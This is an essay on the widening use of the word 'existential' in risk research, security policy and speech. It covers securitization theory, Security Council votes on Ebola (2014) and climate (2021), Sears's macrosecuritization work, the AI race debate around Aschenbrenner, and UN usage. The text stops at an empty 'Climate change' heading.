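# "Existential" as a policy word: what its widening use does to catastrophic risk policy

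## What "existential" means in risk research, security policy and everyday speech

Someone who calls climate change "an existential threat" may mean that humanity could die out, that some countries could cease to exist, or that they regard the outcome as decisive. Political leaders, diplomats and scientists also apply the word to nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and other speakers apply it to far smaller dangers. People who call a danger existential usually want governments to treat it differently from other dangers, so the word's meaning matters for policy.

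An existential threat is literally a threat to the existence of something. The columnist Damon Linker, in The Week's *Our dangerous addiction to political hyperbole*, wrote that this can be a person, a country, a civilization or the world as a whole. Security scholars call the thing threatened the referent object. Speakers often leave it unstated, and risk researchers, security officials and ordinary speakers each assume a different one.

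### Risk research

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. He called risks that are both global and terminal existential, meaning that their outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A fatal car crash is terminal but personal, genocide is terminal but local, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

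The second half of that definition follows from what Bostrom meant by "terminal". A terminal outcome for one person could be death, severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison, and for a people it could be permanent enslavement. By the same logic, humanity can survive and still suffer a terminal outcome.

Bostrom (2013) refined the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk was now one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its "potential for desirable future development". Extinction was one of four classes. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which Bostrom defined as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent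 ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good form but later loses everything.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) dropped the reference to technology. He defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This potential could be destroyed by extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or a dystopia with no exit. As Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out, Ord's "humanity" is broader than the biological species and includes any new moral agents that humans create.

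Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of what a definition limited to extinction would miss. Nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, even if it didn't bring extinction any closer. These outcomes would be permanent, as extinction is, and AI researchers have borrowed the test for that reason. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which grades the ways AI systems could escape human control, uses Ord's idea to separate irreversible outcomes from the rest.

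### Security policy

In security policy and diplomacy, an existential threat is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, usually a state. US President Barack Obama used the phrase this way in Buenos Aires on March 23, 2016, the day after the bombings in Brussels. He said that groups like the Islamic State (ISIS) "can't destroy us; they can't defeat us", and so were "not an existential threat to us", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He withheld the word as part of an argument against overreaction. At the same press conference, he called defeating ISIS his administration's top priority, even though he did not consider the group an existential threat.

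Earlier that month *The Atlantic* had printed a similar remark by Obama, which *A Presidential Perspective on Climate Change and Security* (Bhatiya, 2016) reproduced. He said that ISIS was not an existential threat to the United States, whereas climate change was a potential one "to the entire world". The referent object changed from one country to everybody, but Obama named it both times, so a listener could follow the change.

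Not everyone agreed about ISIS. The columnist Roger Cohen could not see the group as anything but an existential threat to "Western societies", a judgment that The American Conservative's *The Hawks Who Cried "Existential Threat"* attacked as threat inflation. Some of this is a dispute about the facts, but the two sides were also protecting different things. Terrorists who cannot bring down a state might still change how a society lives, and Obama conceded as much in Buenos Aires when he described the group's main power as the power to spread fear. (What a leader gains by making such a declaration is the subject of securitization theory, a separate matter from what the phrase means.)

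The phrase originated in the Cold War, but most of its use came later. Dictionary.com, in its informal entry *existential threat*, dates its spread to the 1960s through the 1980s, "perhaps" because of nuclear weapons. In Google's record of words in printed books, Linker found the phrase first in the late 1950s, then only rarely until the early Reagan years. Its frequency rose sharply over the next two decades, and faster still from the turn of the millennium to 2008, when the data ended. Fear of nuclear war may therefore have created the phrase, but it did not make it common. Dictionary.com points to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which commentators presented terrorism as an existential threat to the West. The linguist Laurence Horn (2013), in *existential*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, asked whether the argument over Iranian or Iraqi missiles and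 Israel had popularized it, a question nobody seems to have settled.

### Everyday speech

The adjective is much older. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) traces it to 1693 and the translated papers of the English bishop Thomas Barlow, who had asked whether it is better not to exist than to be miserable. Existentialist philosophers, from Søren Kierkegaard in the 1840s to Jean-Paul Sartre, later tied it to the individual's task of making a life. The "existential crisis" of a person who finds life pointless comes from them. By 2015 journalists were reporting existential struggles in urban design, jazz, shipping and parenting. Grammarphobia interpreted these uses as attempts to add urgency or drama, a sense that standard dictionaries did not yet recognize.

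Four years later Dictionary.com made "existential" its Word of the Year, partly because so many people were talking about existential threats. Its examples include Mark Zuckerberg's use of the word for Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up Facebook, a headline about the threat to *Roe v. Wade*, and the effect of a recession on small businesses.

A recession can end a small business, so calling it an "existential" threat to that business is literally correct, and only the referent object is small. The struggle to be a good parent threatens nobody's existence, and the word conveys only how much is at stake for the parent. Both uses are forms of widening, the extension of "existential" to smaller referent objects, lesser harms or less direct causes.

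Some philosophers would argue on principle that a threat to one community can be called "existential" as legitimately as a threat to the species. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, accuses risk researchers of treating "existential" as a synonym for all of human existence in crisis and of ignoring the tradition behind the word, which starts from the lives of particular, embodied people. The chapter concludes that reducing existential risk makes sense only where it confronts concrete suffering, such as the suffering caused by colonialism or racism.

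### Where each usage draws its line

Researchers use the term "global catastrophic risk" for a risk of very severe worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Thresholds vary, but Cremer and Kemp (2024) report in *Democratising Risk* that definitions tend to be based on a large loss of life, such as 10% of the world's population. Some laws now set their own tests. Researchers usually count every existential risk as a global catastrophic risk, though most global catastrophes would not be existential.

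| Event | Everyday speech | Security policy | Risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recession closes a family business | Existential for the owners | Not existential | Local and endurable |
| An invader wipes out a state | Existential | Existential for that state | Local and terminal |
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity | Existential | Existential only for states that collapse | Global catastrophe, not existential |
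| Civilization collapses everywhere and never recovers | Existential | Existential for every state | Existential |
| Humanity dies out | Existential | Existential for every state | Existential |

In risk research, the threshold for calling a risk existential is very high. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a conventional world war as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not qualify as existential either, though Bostrom calls it a possible terminal risk for the cities under attack. An Indian or Pakistani defence minister would surely call the same war existential, and that would be correct usage in security policy.

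Linker ran into this gap when writing about climate change. The Black Death killed roughly 75 million of the 400 to 450 million people alive, the equivalent of well over a billion today. Linker asked whether warming that killed that many would deserve to be called an existential threat to the human race when several billion people survived. In risk research it would not, unless the survivors could never recover. Many people would find that answer absurd, and it does sound callous when people also use the word to say how much a disaster matters. Bostrom anticipated this reaction and wrote that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious.

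### Why researchers set extinction apart

Part of the case is practical. Earthquakes, epidemics and wars have happened many times, and societies learned to manage them by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. People also cannot hedge against it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how people respond to the two kinds of danger, notes that parents can partly offset their own mortality by having children, which does not help if everyone dies.

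The larger part concerns the people who would never live. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the 99% war and extinction, because survivors could rebuild and civilization might have almost all of its history ahead.

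Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support a billion people at a time, which gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humankind should, as a rule of thumb, give priority to preventing existential catastrophe over almost any other good.

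Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it occurs. But, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, there is no agreed value for humanity's future, so whoever uses the formula has to supply one. Bostrom's result, unlike the point about recovery, depends on counting a life that might begin in a million years as equal to a life now.

### Whose idea of a good future?

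Cremer and Kemp apply this objection to the definitions themselves, arguing that the standard ones rest on an unusual set of beliefs: that technology should carry people beyond the human condition, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the far future outweighs the present. Their test case is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts that world as permanent stagnation and so puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year, though few people would group the two.

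They think the same objection applies to Ord's more neutral wording. We have to know what humanity's potential is before we can identify threats to it, yet Ord would leave that question to a long collective reflection after the risks are under control. They also ask how much potential must be lost, and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, before the loss counts as existential. They propose that researchers study the likelihood of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethics of either. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly misreported this figure as the chance of extinction.

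One reply is that extinction, at least, can be defined without appeal to contested values. Greaves defines it as the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" and classes this definition as purely descriptive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would go further and reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction. They found writers on both sides of the AI debate using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and most of those writers have extinction in mind anyway.

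The reply works, but Greaves rejects the extinction-only definition as too narrow because it leaves out permanent dictatorship and collapse without recovery, which may be nearly as bad. A descriptive definition also settles only which events count. Philosophers still dispute whether extinction would be a very great loss, and some doubt that it can be bad for people who never come to exist. Still, Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so the disagreement is mostly about outcomes in which people survive. Even the strictest usage of the word was therefore imprecise, regardless of how politicians used it.

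### What mixing the senses could do

Researchers, governments and the public use "existential" with very different thresholds, which may affect policy when the word passes between them. One fear is dilution, in which the worst risks lose their priority because many lesser ones carry the same label. Bostrom warned in a 2013 paper against wasting scarce altruism on less effective projects, and a label applied to every risk cannot help anyone choose among them. Dilution would show in budgets and agendas, with money and staff for preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics shrinking, or growing more slowly, as other items joined the list.

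Backlash would instead appear in how audiences respond. People who had heard the word too often, or heard it applied to dangers they consider manageable, would believe the next warning less or turn against the policy that came with it. Linker predicted this, writing that "the more we exaggerate, the less we believe."

Using the word more widely might also attract allies. A low-lying island state that expects to lose its land to the sea may have little interest in human extinction as an abstract problem, but it could support a treaty or a fund that covers both dangers under one name. Evidence of such a coalition would be commitments from governments that would otherwise have stayed away, which are harder to show than a long list of speeches. Wider use could bring more governments to a negotiation and still leave less money for the worst risks.

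## How calling something an existential threat is meant to produce action

Securitization theory is the main academic account of how calling a danger existential gets leaders permission to break normal rules, for instance to close a border or spend outside the budget. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the theory its standard form. Their circle became known as the Copenhagen School.

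### The steps

In this theory, people create a security issue by speaking, much as they make a promise by saying "I promise". A speaker with enough standing to get a hearing claims that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", the thing to be protected. The speaker says the threat is urgent because no other problem will matter once the referent object is gone, then asks an audience to accept exceptional measures. If the audience accepts, the issue moves "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase that E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes from the 1998 book.

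The claim does not have to be true, and the speaker does not have to use the word "existential". The referent object, the thing said to be threatened, can also be small. A threat to a currency or a language can go through the same steps as a threat to the species, so the theory does not rule out wider use of the term.

The audience depends on what the speaker wants. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) lists publics, legislatures and other stakeholders, who must believe in the threat and tolerate the response. Its examples of success include US export controls on semiconductors and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers. Talk of "strategic competition" with China had already prepared the audience for both.

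Scholars disagree about what counts as successfully calling something an existential threat. For Buzan and his co-authors, it is enough that the audience accepts the claim, even if exceptional measures never follow. By that standard the European Union succeeded with semiconductors, because it established that losing access to them would be an existential threat, as Farrand recounts in *Promising security, delivering dependency*. But building up chip production takes years, and the language of emergency suits measures that a government can take at once, so persuading people of the threat may not get the factories built. Other scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, reject a clean division between normal and exceptional politics.

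Wæver often preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, which he called desecuritization. According to Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023), many critical scholars in the 1990s wanted governments to treat poverty, gender equality and the environment as security issues, and Wæver objected that they had not considered how the "us-and-them" logic of security would affect the politics of those fields. The modern practice of security came out of the national security institutions that states built from around 1940, and it kept their habits. Martin's *Climate Change and Global Security* lists the dangers that critics associate with securitization: a stronger executive, secrecy, suspended rights, state violence and a weaker rule of law. In ordinary politics, by contrast, opponents can object and budgets have to compete. On this view, an existential claim has drawbacks even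 when it works, regardless of whether people grow tired of the word.

### Ebola and climate change in the Security Council

The UN Security Council is a good place to study these steps because the speakers, their requests and the audience's response are all on record. It has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. Its set phrase for a danger within its powers is a "threat to international peace and security".

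On September 18, 2014, the UN Security Council met about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It had met only twice before on the security implications of a public health issue, both times on AIDS (Ban, 2014, *Secretary-General's Remarks to the Security Council on Ebola*). Liberia's foreign minister said the virus had infected nearly 2,800 people in Liberia and killed 1,500 (Ngafuan, 2014, *Statement by H.E. Augustine Kpehe Ngafuan*). It had infected 170 health workers, 80 of whom had died. Pregnant women and people with malaria or measles were also losing care.

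Those figures describe a health disaster, and Ngafuan also had to explain why the Security Council should take it up. Liberia had been at peace since 2003, after fourteen years of civil conflict. He argued that Ebola was distracting the government from reforming its security forces, finding work for former fighters and curbing the trade in small arms, and that this distraction put peace at risk across the region. He asked for more help, delivered faster, and urged governments that had restricted travel from the affected countries to reconsider. Neither his statement nor the resolution that followed contains the word "existential".

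The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, determining that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak made it a threat to international peace and security. The American representative counted 130 co-sponsors, the most ever, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The Council urged governments to send medical staff and field hospitals and called on them to lift travel restrictions, but it did not order anyone to act. Its only formal decision was to keep the matter on its agenda.

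At the same meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an emergency health mission, UNMEER, to lead a response that the UN thought had to grow about twentyfold. By November, according to the United Nations, the Council was crediting "considerable" international efforts with important progress, and the UN's Ebola envoy reported that response capacities had expanded substantially. How much of this the resolution caused is unclear, because the response had begun before the vote. Ban had already announced the mission, and Ngafuan was already thanking the United States for promising troops and treatment units. The vote probably did help to bring in other donors.

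Seven years later, on December 13, 2021, the Council voted on a climate security draft by Ireland and Niger, and this time Russia vetoed it. Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) counted 113 co-sponsors, the second-highest number in the Council's history after the Ebola resolution's 134.

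The sponsors had asked for little. According to the Third World Network, the resolution would have had the Secretary-General report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda, and would have made climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. But it would also have been the first resolution about climate and security as a subject in its own right, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. Earlier resolutions had mentioned warming only in connection with particular places, such as Iraq and some African countries.

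| | Ebola, September 2014 | Climate change, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An epidemic that was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries | Warming that could inflame tension and conflict |
| Request | Immediate aid and an end to travel restrictions | A report within two years and a change to conflict-prevention strategies |
| Co-sponsors | 130 or 134 | 113 |
| Vote | Unanimous | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention |
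| Result | Adopted | Russian veto |

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records the objections. Russia's ambassador disputed any direct, general link between climate change and international security, and said the draft diverted attention from the deeper causes of conflicts. India's ambassador said that his country was "second to none" on climate action but that the Council was the wrong place for it. The UN climate convention works by consensus, while the Council does not and, in India's view, does not reflect the interests of developing countries. India also wanted $1 trillion in climate finance from rich countries and suspected them of diverting attention from it. China's ambassador accepted that climate change could affect peace, but warned that the "securitization" of climate issues might give developed countries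 new excuses to avoid their commitments.

Most of the audience accepted the claim. Twelve of the Council's 15 members and a clear majority of the UN's 193 member states supported the draft, but a single veto blocked it. Under majority voting, the same speech act would have succeeded. The success of an existential claim can therefore depend less on how many people it persuades than on who holds a veto.

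The sponsors had also left out most of the steps before that. They claimed that time was short but asked for a report in two years. Estonia's delegate made the plainest statement about survival, saying after the vote that climate change threatened the existence of some states, including small island developing states. Ireland called the resolution "a modest step", and the United States called it small and practical. Opponents saw a large change in who would have authority over climate policy, which would have outlasted any single report. According to *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, the two sides had largely talked past each other for years. Russia had accepted a decision on climate cooperation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that same month, which suggests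 that its objection had much to do with the venue.

Money and blame probably mattered more than rivalry with the West in the difference between the two votes. Rivalry alone does not explain it, since Russia voted for the Ebola resolution only six months after annexing Crimea. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that Ebola was not "the making of any of our countries", and nobody's emissions were at issue. Kenya voted for the climate draft but declined to co-sponsor it, and its ambassador asked why some of the draft's strongest supporters had resisted commitments at the Glasgow climate summit a month earlier. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) summarizes research by the political scientist Arias, who argues that permanent members gain control of an issue by moving it to the Council, while small island states may resist losing that control. This would also explain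 India's complaint.

### Risks need different remedies from threats

Perhaps the climate draft was never a proper securitizing move. In 2012 Olaf Corry proposed a separate concept, riskification, to describe how governments and experts often present climate change as a long-term risk to manage by precaution, without an enemy or an emergency. Hobson and Corry explain that a threat involves a direct causal chain leading to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that would make harm possible in the future.

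Threats and risks call for different remedies. A government tries to deter a threat, destroy it or keep it out, and can stop when the threat has gone. To deal with a risk, it changes its own conduct and reduces its exposure, for instance by cutting emissions or keeping spare hospital beds, and this work has no obvious end. In 2014 the Council was mostly dealing with a threat, a spreading virus that treatment units could contain, although it also urged the three worst-hit governments to build health systems that would last. In 2021 the sponsors described a risk and proposed analysis, reporting and prevention, which suit a risk, but they took it to the Council, whose special powers are for threats.

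Riskification avoids most of what worried Wæver, but it gives nobody a reason to put an issue ahead of others. The chip shortage and the climate draft both show why advocates use stronger language. When advocates do, Hobson and Corry worry that the resulting emergency powers might never lapse. Emergency powers against a threat should end when the threat does, but a risk is never quite gone. Their example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom about technologies that could let a few people destroy civilization. They see it as a sign that such thinking can lead to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing.

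### When the referent object is humanity

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization in 2009 for cases in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as the West, Islam or the human species. The theory is difficult to apply in practice to dangers to everyone, which risk researchers care about most. A president who declares a threat to the nation commands an army and a treasury, but nobody holds an equivalent office for humanity, so anyone who declares a threat on its behalf has to persuade the governments that have the means to act.

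The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears studied why those governments so often fail to act. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, contrasts two ways of describing the same danger. "Humanity securitization" presents it as a threat to everyone, which favours cooperation and mutual restraint. "National securitization" presents a rival state as the threat, which favours getting ahead of that rival. Sears found that the great powers can agree on extraordinary action when the first description prevails among them, but when the second prevails, they fear "the Other" more than the danger they share.

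He named three conditions that decide which story wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups on each side have, and what leaders believe about the threat. He examined in detail the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and artificial intelligence since 2014.

Atomic energy is the clearest example of this mechanism. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of recent work that builds on Sears. The United States did propose international control in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States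 still had one.

### How well does the finding hold up?

Sears also compared a wider set of ten attempts at macrosecuritization. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reports that the great powers came to agree on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, climate change, AI or biodiversity loss. Sears treated the ozone hole as at least a partial success, and he counted global warming and the later "climate emergency" as separate attempts. Four of the ten therefore succeeded at least partly, a better record than the phrase "macrosecuritization failure" suggests.

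Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the same rivalries and industries recur. The sample also includes only cases where somebody invoked the survival of humanity and scholars noticed. It leaves out dangers that governments handled quietly without such appeals, and dangers that nobody managed to raise.

Some of the coding is debatable. Belfield, who admired Sears's work, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also asked about the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which he considered an excellent example of great-power agreement. If the convention were recoded as a failure and the missile limits were added as a success, the number of successes would stay the same, but the explanation would have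 to fit different cases.

A more basic problem is circularity. Sears defined failure as a response by states that is not enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. If a researcher then decides which story prevailed by looking at what governments did, national securitization will always accompany failure. A fair test would first use speeches and internal papers to establish which story prevailed before the decision, then look at the result. Sears's three conditions help, since at least the balance of power can be judged without knowing the outcome.

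Two kinds of case would count against him. In one, governments think mainly of national advantage and reduce the danger anyway. The missile limits may be an example, and so may non-proliferation, because states with the bomb had selfish reasons to stop others from getting it. In the other, the great powers do not treat one another as the threat and still fail to act. The 2021 climate vote comes close. India and China argued about money, responsibility and the proper forum, and neither claimed that a rival's climate policy endangered its survival.

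Other scholars offer different explanations. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, count every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons and climate change as a failure so far, a stricter judgment than Sears's. They look for the cause in how such warnings treat humanity's time as something that could run out. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the source for the summary of the atomic case, adds that agreement can arrive too late. People did not agree on the danger when the bomb was new, and by the time many did, states had built their defences around it. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major war rarer, which benefits people now, while much of the risk falls on later generations. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name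 it among their country's biggest problems. Their governments could therefore keep the weapons without facing much public pressure, whatever the state of great-power relations.

Sears's finding is best taken as a warning about a common way these efforts fail. The evidence does not show that framing a threat as national always defeats them, or that framing it as a threat to humanity would usually succeed.

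### The argument over AI

The dispute that best fits Sears's theory came after his death. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence in an effort he called "the Project".

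A critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essays counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". "Existential" appears seven times. Three of those uses refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one clearly refers to the risk that AI itself poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner said the scenario that most kept him up at night was China or another adversary stealing a key AI model. AI safety researchers had used "existential" for the end of humanity's future, but Aschenbrenner, who came from their circle, used it more often for losing to a rival.

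The critic thought this would make things worse. Once survival seems to depend on winning, no lead feels large enough to justify slowing down. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the Cold War the United States raced to close a "missile gap" that did not exist. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believed, a rival that saw it coming might attack first. The essays also briefly dismiss a pause in AI development, although governments might find it fairly easy to forgo a project so expensive that only they could afford it.

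Aschenbrenner sees the danger differently. He thinks the problem of controlling superintelligence can be solved, perhaps within months, if the leading project has time to work on it. A lead of one or two years would give it "a reasonable margin to get safety right", but a lead of one or two months would not. He therefore regards strong security and a fast American programme as safety measures, and a government as a better custodian than a private company. Some readers who were unenthusiastic about a race came to accept part of this argument, because they saw too much political opposition to any other kind of action and thought national security officials might be the only people able to overcome it.

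The critic's use of history is weaker than it looks. International control of atomic energy was never tried, so its defeat in 1946 doesn't show whether it would have made the world safer. The critic conceded that humanity securitization would be harder to achieve and might have a smaller effect. Aschenbrenner has to assume that leaders who won a race by treating it as a matter of survival would then choose to use their lead to be cautious. A great deal depends on whether China would agree to a verifiable limit, which neither side can settle.

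Later evidence on American policy partly supports the critic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examined what AI companies wrote when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security, and Amazon argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served the country's security. The article argues that once policymakers equate security with being ahead in AI, any rule starts to look like a question of national survival, which gives them an almost irresistible argument against meaningful regulation.

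A national framing does not always lead to deregulation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, found that all three describe AI as a threat in similar terms but govern it differently. Chinese officials treat AI's dangers as challenges to social stability and national development, and the state regulates AI comprehensively as a result. Much depends on whether a government is more afraid of falling behind or of losing control at home, a distinction that Sears's two stories do not make.

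### Who would act for humanity?

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a policy framework that makes humankind the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. States and global institutions would protect it through mutual restraint, resilience and planning across generations. He argued that existing frameworks cannot protect humankind. "Human security" concerns individual citizens, and national security can make the danger worse, because the weapons and technologies that states build for their own protection could themselves destroy everyone.

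Hobson and Corry accept that national security is a poor fit for such dangers, but they doubt that anyone can separate the idea of security from the state and keep only its useful parts. Someone has to decide what threatens humanity and what may be done in its name. Without a world government, that power would fall to the states and officials who already have the most power, and existential security could become the practice of "a global security elite". They point out that people have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilization, often while excluding others from both. Speaking of a single "humanity" also hides large differences in who creates the risks and who suffers from them.

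Their argument is about what could happen, and they cite no government that has seized powers in the name of existential security. The Ebola response is a mild counterexample, because the Security Council declared an emergency at the affected countries' request and used the declaration to ask other governments for help and open borders. But India raised a very similar objection in 2021. It did not want to hand climate policy to a body in which five countries hold permanent seats and vetoes, even for a worthy cause.

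Sears came to share some of the worry. Belfield recalls a conversation in 2020 in which Sears asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference". In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) has since developed Sears's framework for nuclear policy in a way that partly meets the objection. Lewis-Jones argues that national and existential security are often intertwined, because a state cannot survive the collapse of civilization. The proposed remedy is mainly to restore relations between the great powers and move towards "common security", in which rivals restrain one another. This requires no new authority to speak for humanity, but the great powers would have to trust each other again, and Sears blamed the failures on the lack of that trust.

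## Who has used the word at the United Nations, and for which dangers

Governments claim to speak for humanity most often at the United Nations, which publishes transcripts of what they say and the texts they agree on. Few researchers have used these records to study which dangers officials call existential. The evidence so far suggests that, until about 2020, the word appeared in UN documents mainly in reference to nuclear war. António Guterres, who became Secretary-General in 2017, has since applied it to climate change, artificial intelligence, disinformation and inequality as well. Governments use it much more sparingly in the texts they negotiate together.

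### What researchers have counted

Boyd and Wilson (2020) came closest to a count in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*. They searched the very large UN Digital Library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned other dangers or existential risk in general.

Boyd and Wilson took this to mean that the UN was neglecting the other dangers. They wanted member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, much as the UN already tries to reduce the threats from nuclear war, asteroids and comets.

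The count is weaker evidence of neglect than Boyd and Wilson supposed, because the UN often works on a danger without calling it existential. The Security Council's 2014 Ebola resolution, for example, did not contain the word. Asteroids are a better example, because Boyd and Wilson present the UN's work on them as a model, yet they found few mentions of any existential risk besides nuclear war.

The total is also too small to show a trend, since 97 mentions over the UN's first 75 years average little more than one a year. And it gives a resolution that most governments approved the same weight as a paper that one delegation wrote.

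The General Debate, the annual session in which member states address the General Assembly, is a better source for tracing change. Every government can speak each year and chooses its own subjects, so the speeches are a fair guide to what each wants the others to hear. UN Speeches' *United Nations General Debate Corpus* holds the official transcripts for every member state since 1946, and anyone can search them by country, topic, word or year, but nobody seems to have published a count of "existential" in these speeches by danger and year.

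Such a count would be difficult because a search for "existential" alone misses too much. In the 2023 debate, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans" without using the word. Another speaker that week placed AI among the "existential threats that we are facing", then described cyberattacks on hospitals and machines that decide matters of life and death. Netanyahu's warning was closer to what risk researchers mean, but the search would find only the other speech. It would also need to include phrases such as "extinction", "survival" and "our very existence". Many leaders speak in languages other than English, so an English count partly measures translators' habits.

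Someone would then have to read every passage and record both the danger and who or what it threatens. The same words may refer to one disappearing island or to all of humanity, and a search program cannot reliably tell these apart. At least two people should classify the same passages separately, so that readers can see how often they agree.

The last step is to correct for the total number of words spoken, because the UN has far more members than it had in 1946 and speeches vary in length. Suppose that leaders used the word 30 times in each of two years, but the earlier year had 150 speeches averaging 3,000 words and the later year had 190 averaging 2,000. The rate would have risen from 6.7 to 7.9 uses per 100,000 words. Reporting the share of speeches that contain the word would also help, since one speaker can use it ten times.

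The collection covers member states, so the Secretary-General's speeches would need a separate count. Many of the best-known recent uses of the word are his, and they do not represent the views of governments.

### Nuclear weapons

In *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report on the UN's future, Guterres wrote that some global risks are "even existential" and gave nuclear weapons as his example. He wrote that with the nuclear age, "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". This is the strict sense of the word, and it may have come fairly directly from risk research. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021), written for the effective altruism movement, notes the resemblance to Toby Ord's *The precipice*. Ord had contributed to the UN report as an outside expert.

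In January 2025, Guterres told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nuclear war was no longer the only existential threat to humanity, and that the climate crisis and the "ungoverned expansion" of AI had joined it. Global Issues reported the speech in *At Davos, Guterres slams backsliding on climate commitments*, a reprint from the UN's own news service.

Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), again from the UN's news service, reported that in September 2026 Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Anyone worried about dilution will find this list alarming, because it leaves out nuclear war, the danger with the oldest claim to the word, and includes inequality, which by itself would not end humanity.

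But a short list in a press conference is weak evidence that Guterres's priorities had changed. At the same event he asked for ceasefires and spoke at length about the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine. Six days later, in his farewell address to the General Assembly, he put peace and security first among four "great tests of power". Wars between or near nuclear-armed states clearly still worried him, but he had stopped using "existential" to express that worry, at least on that occasion.

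### Climate change

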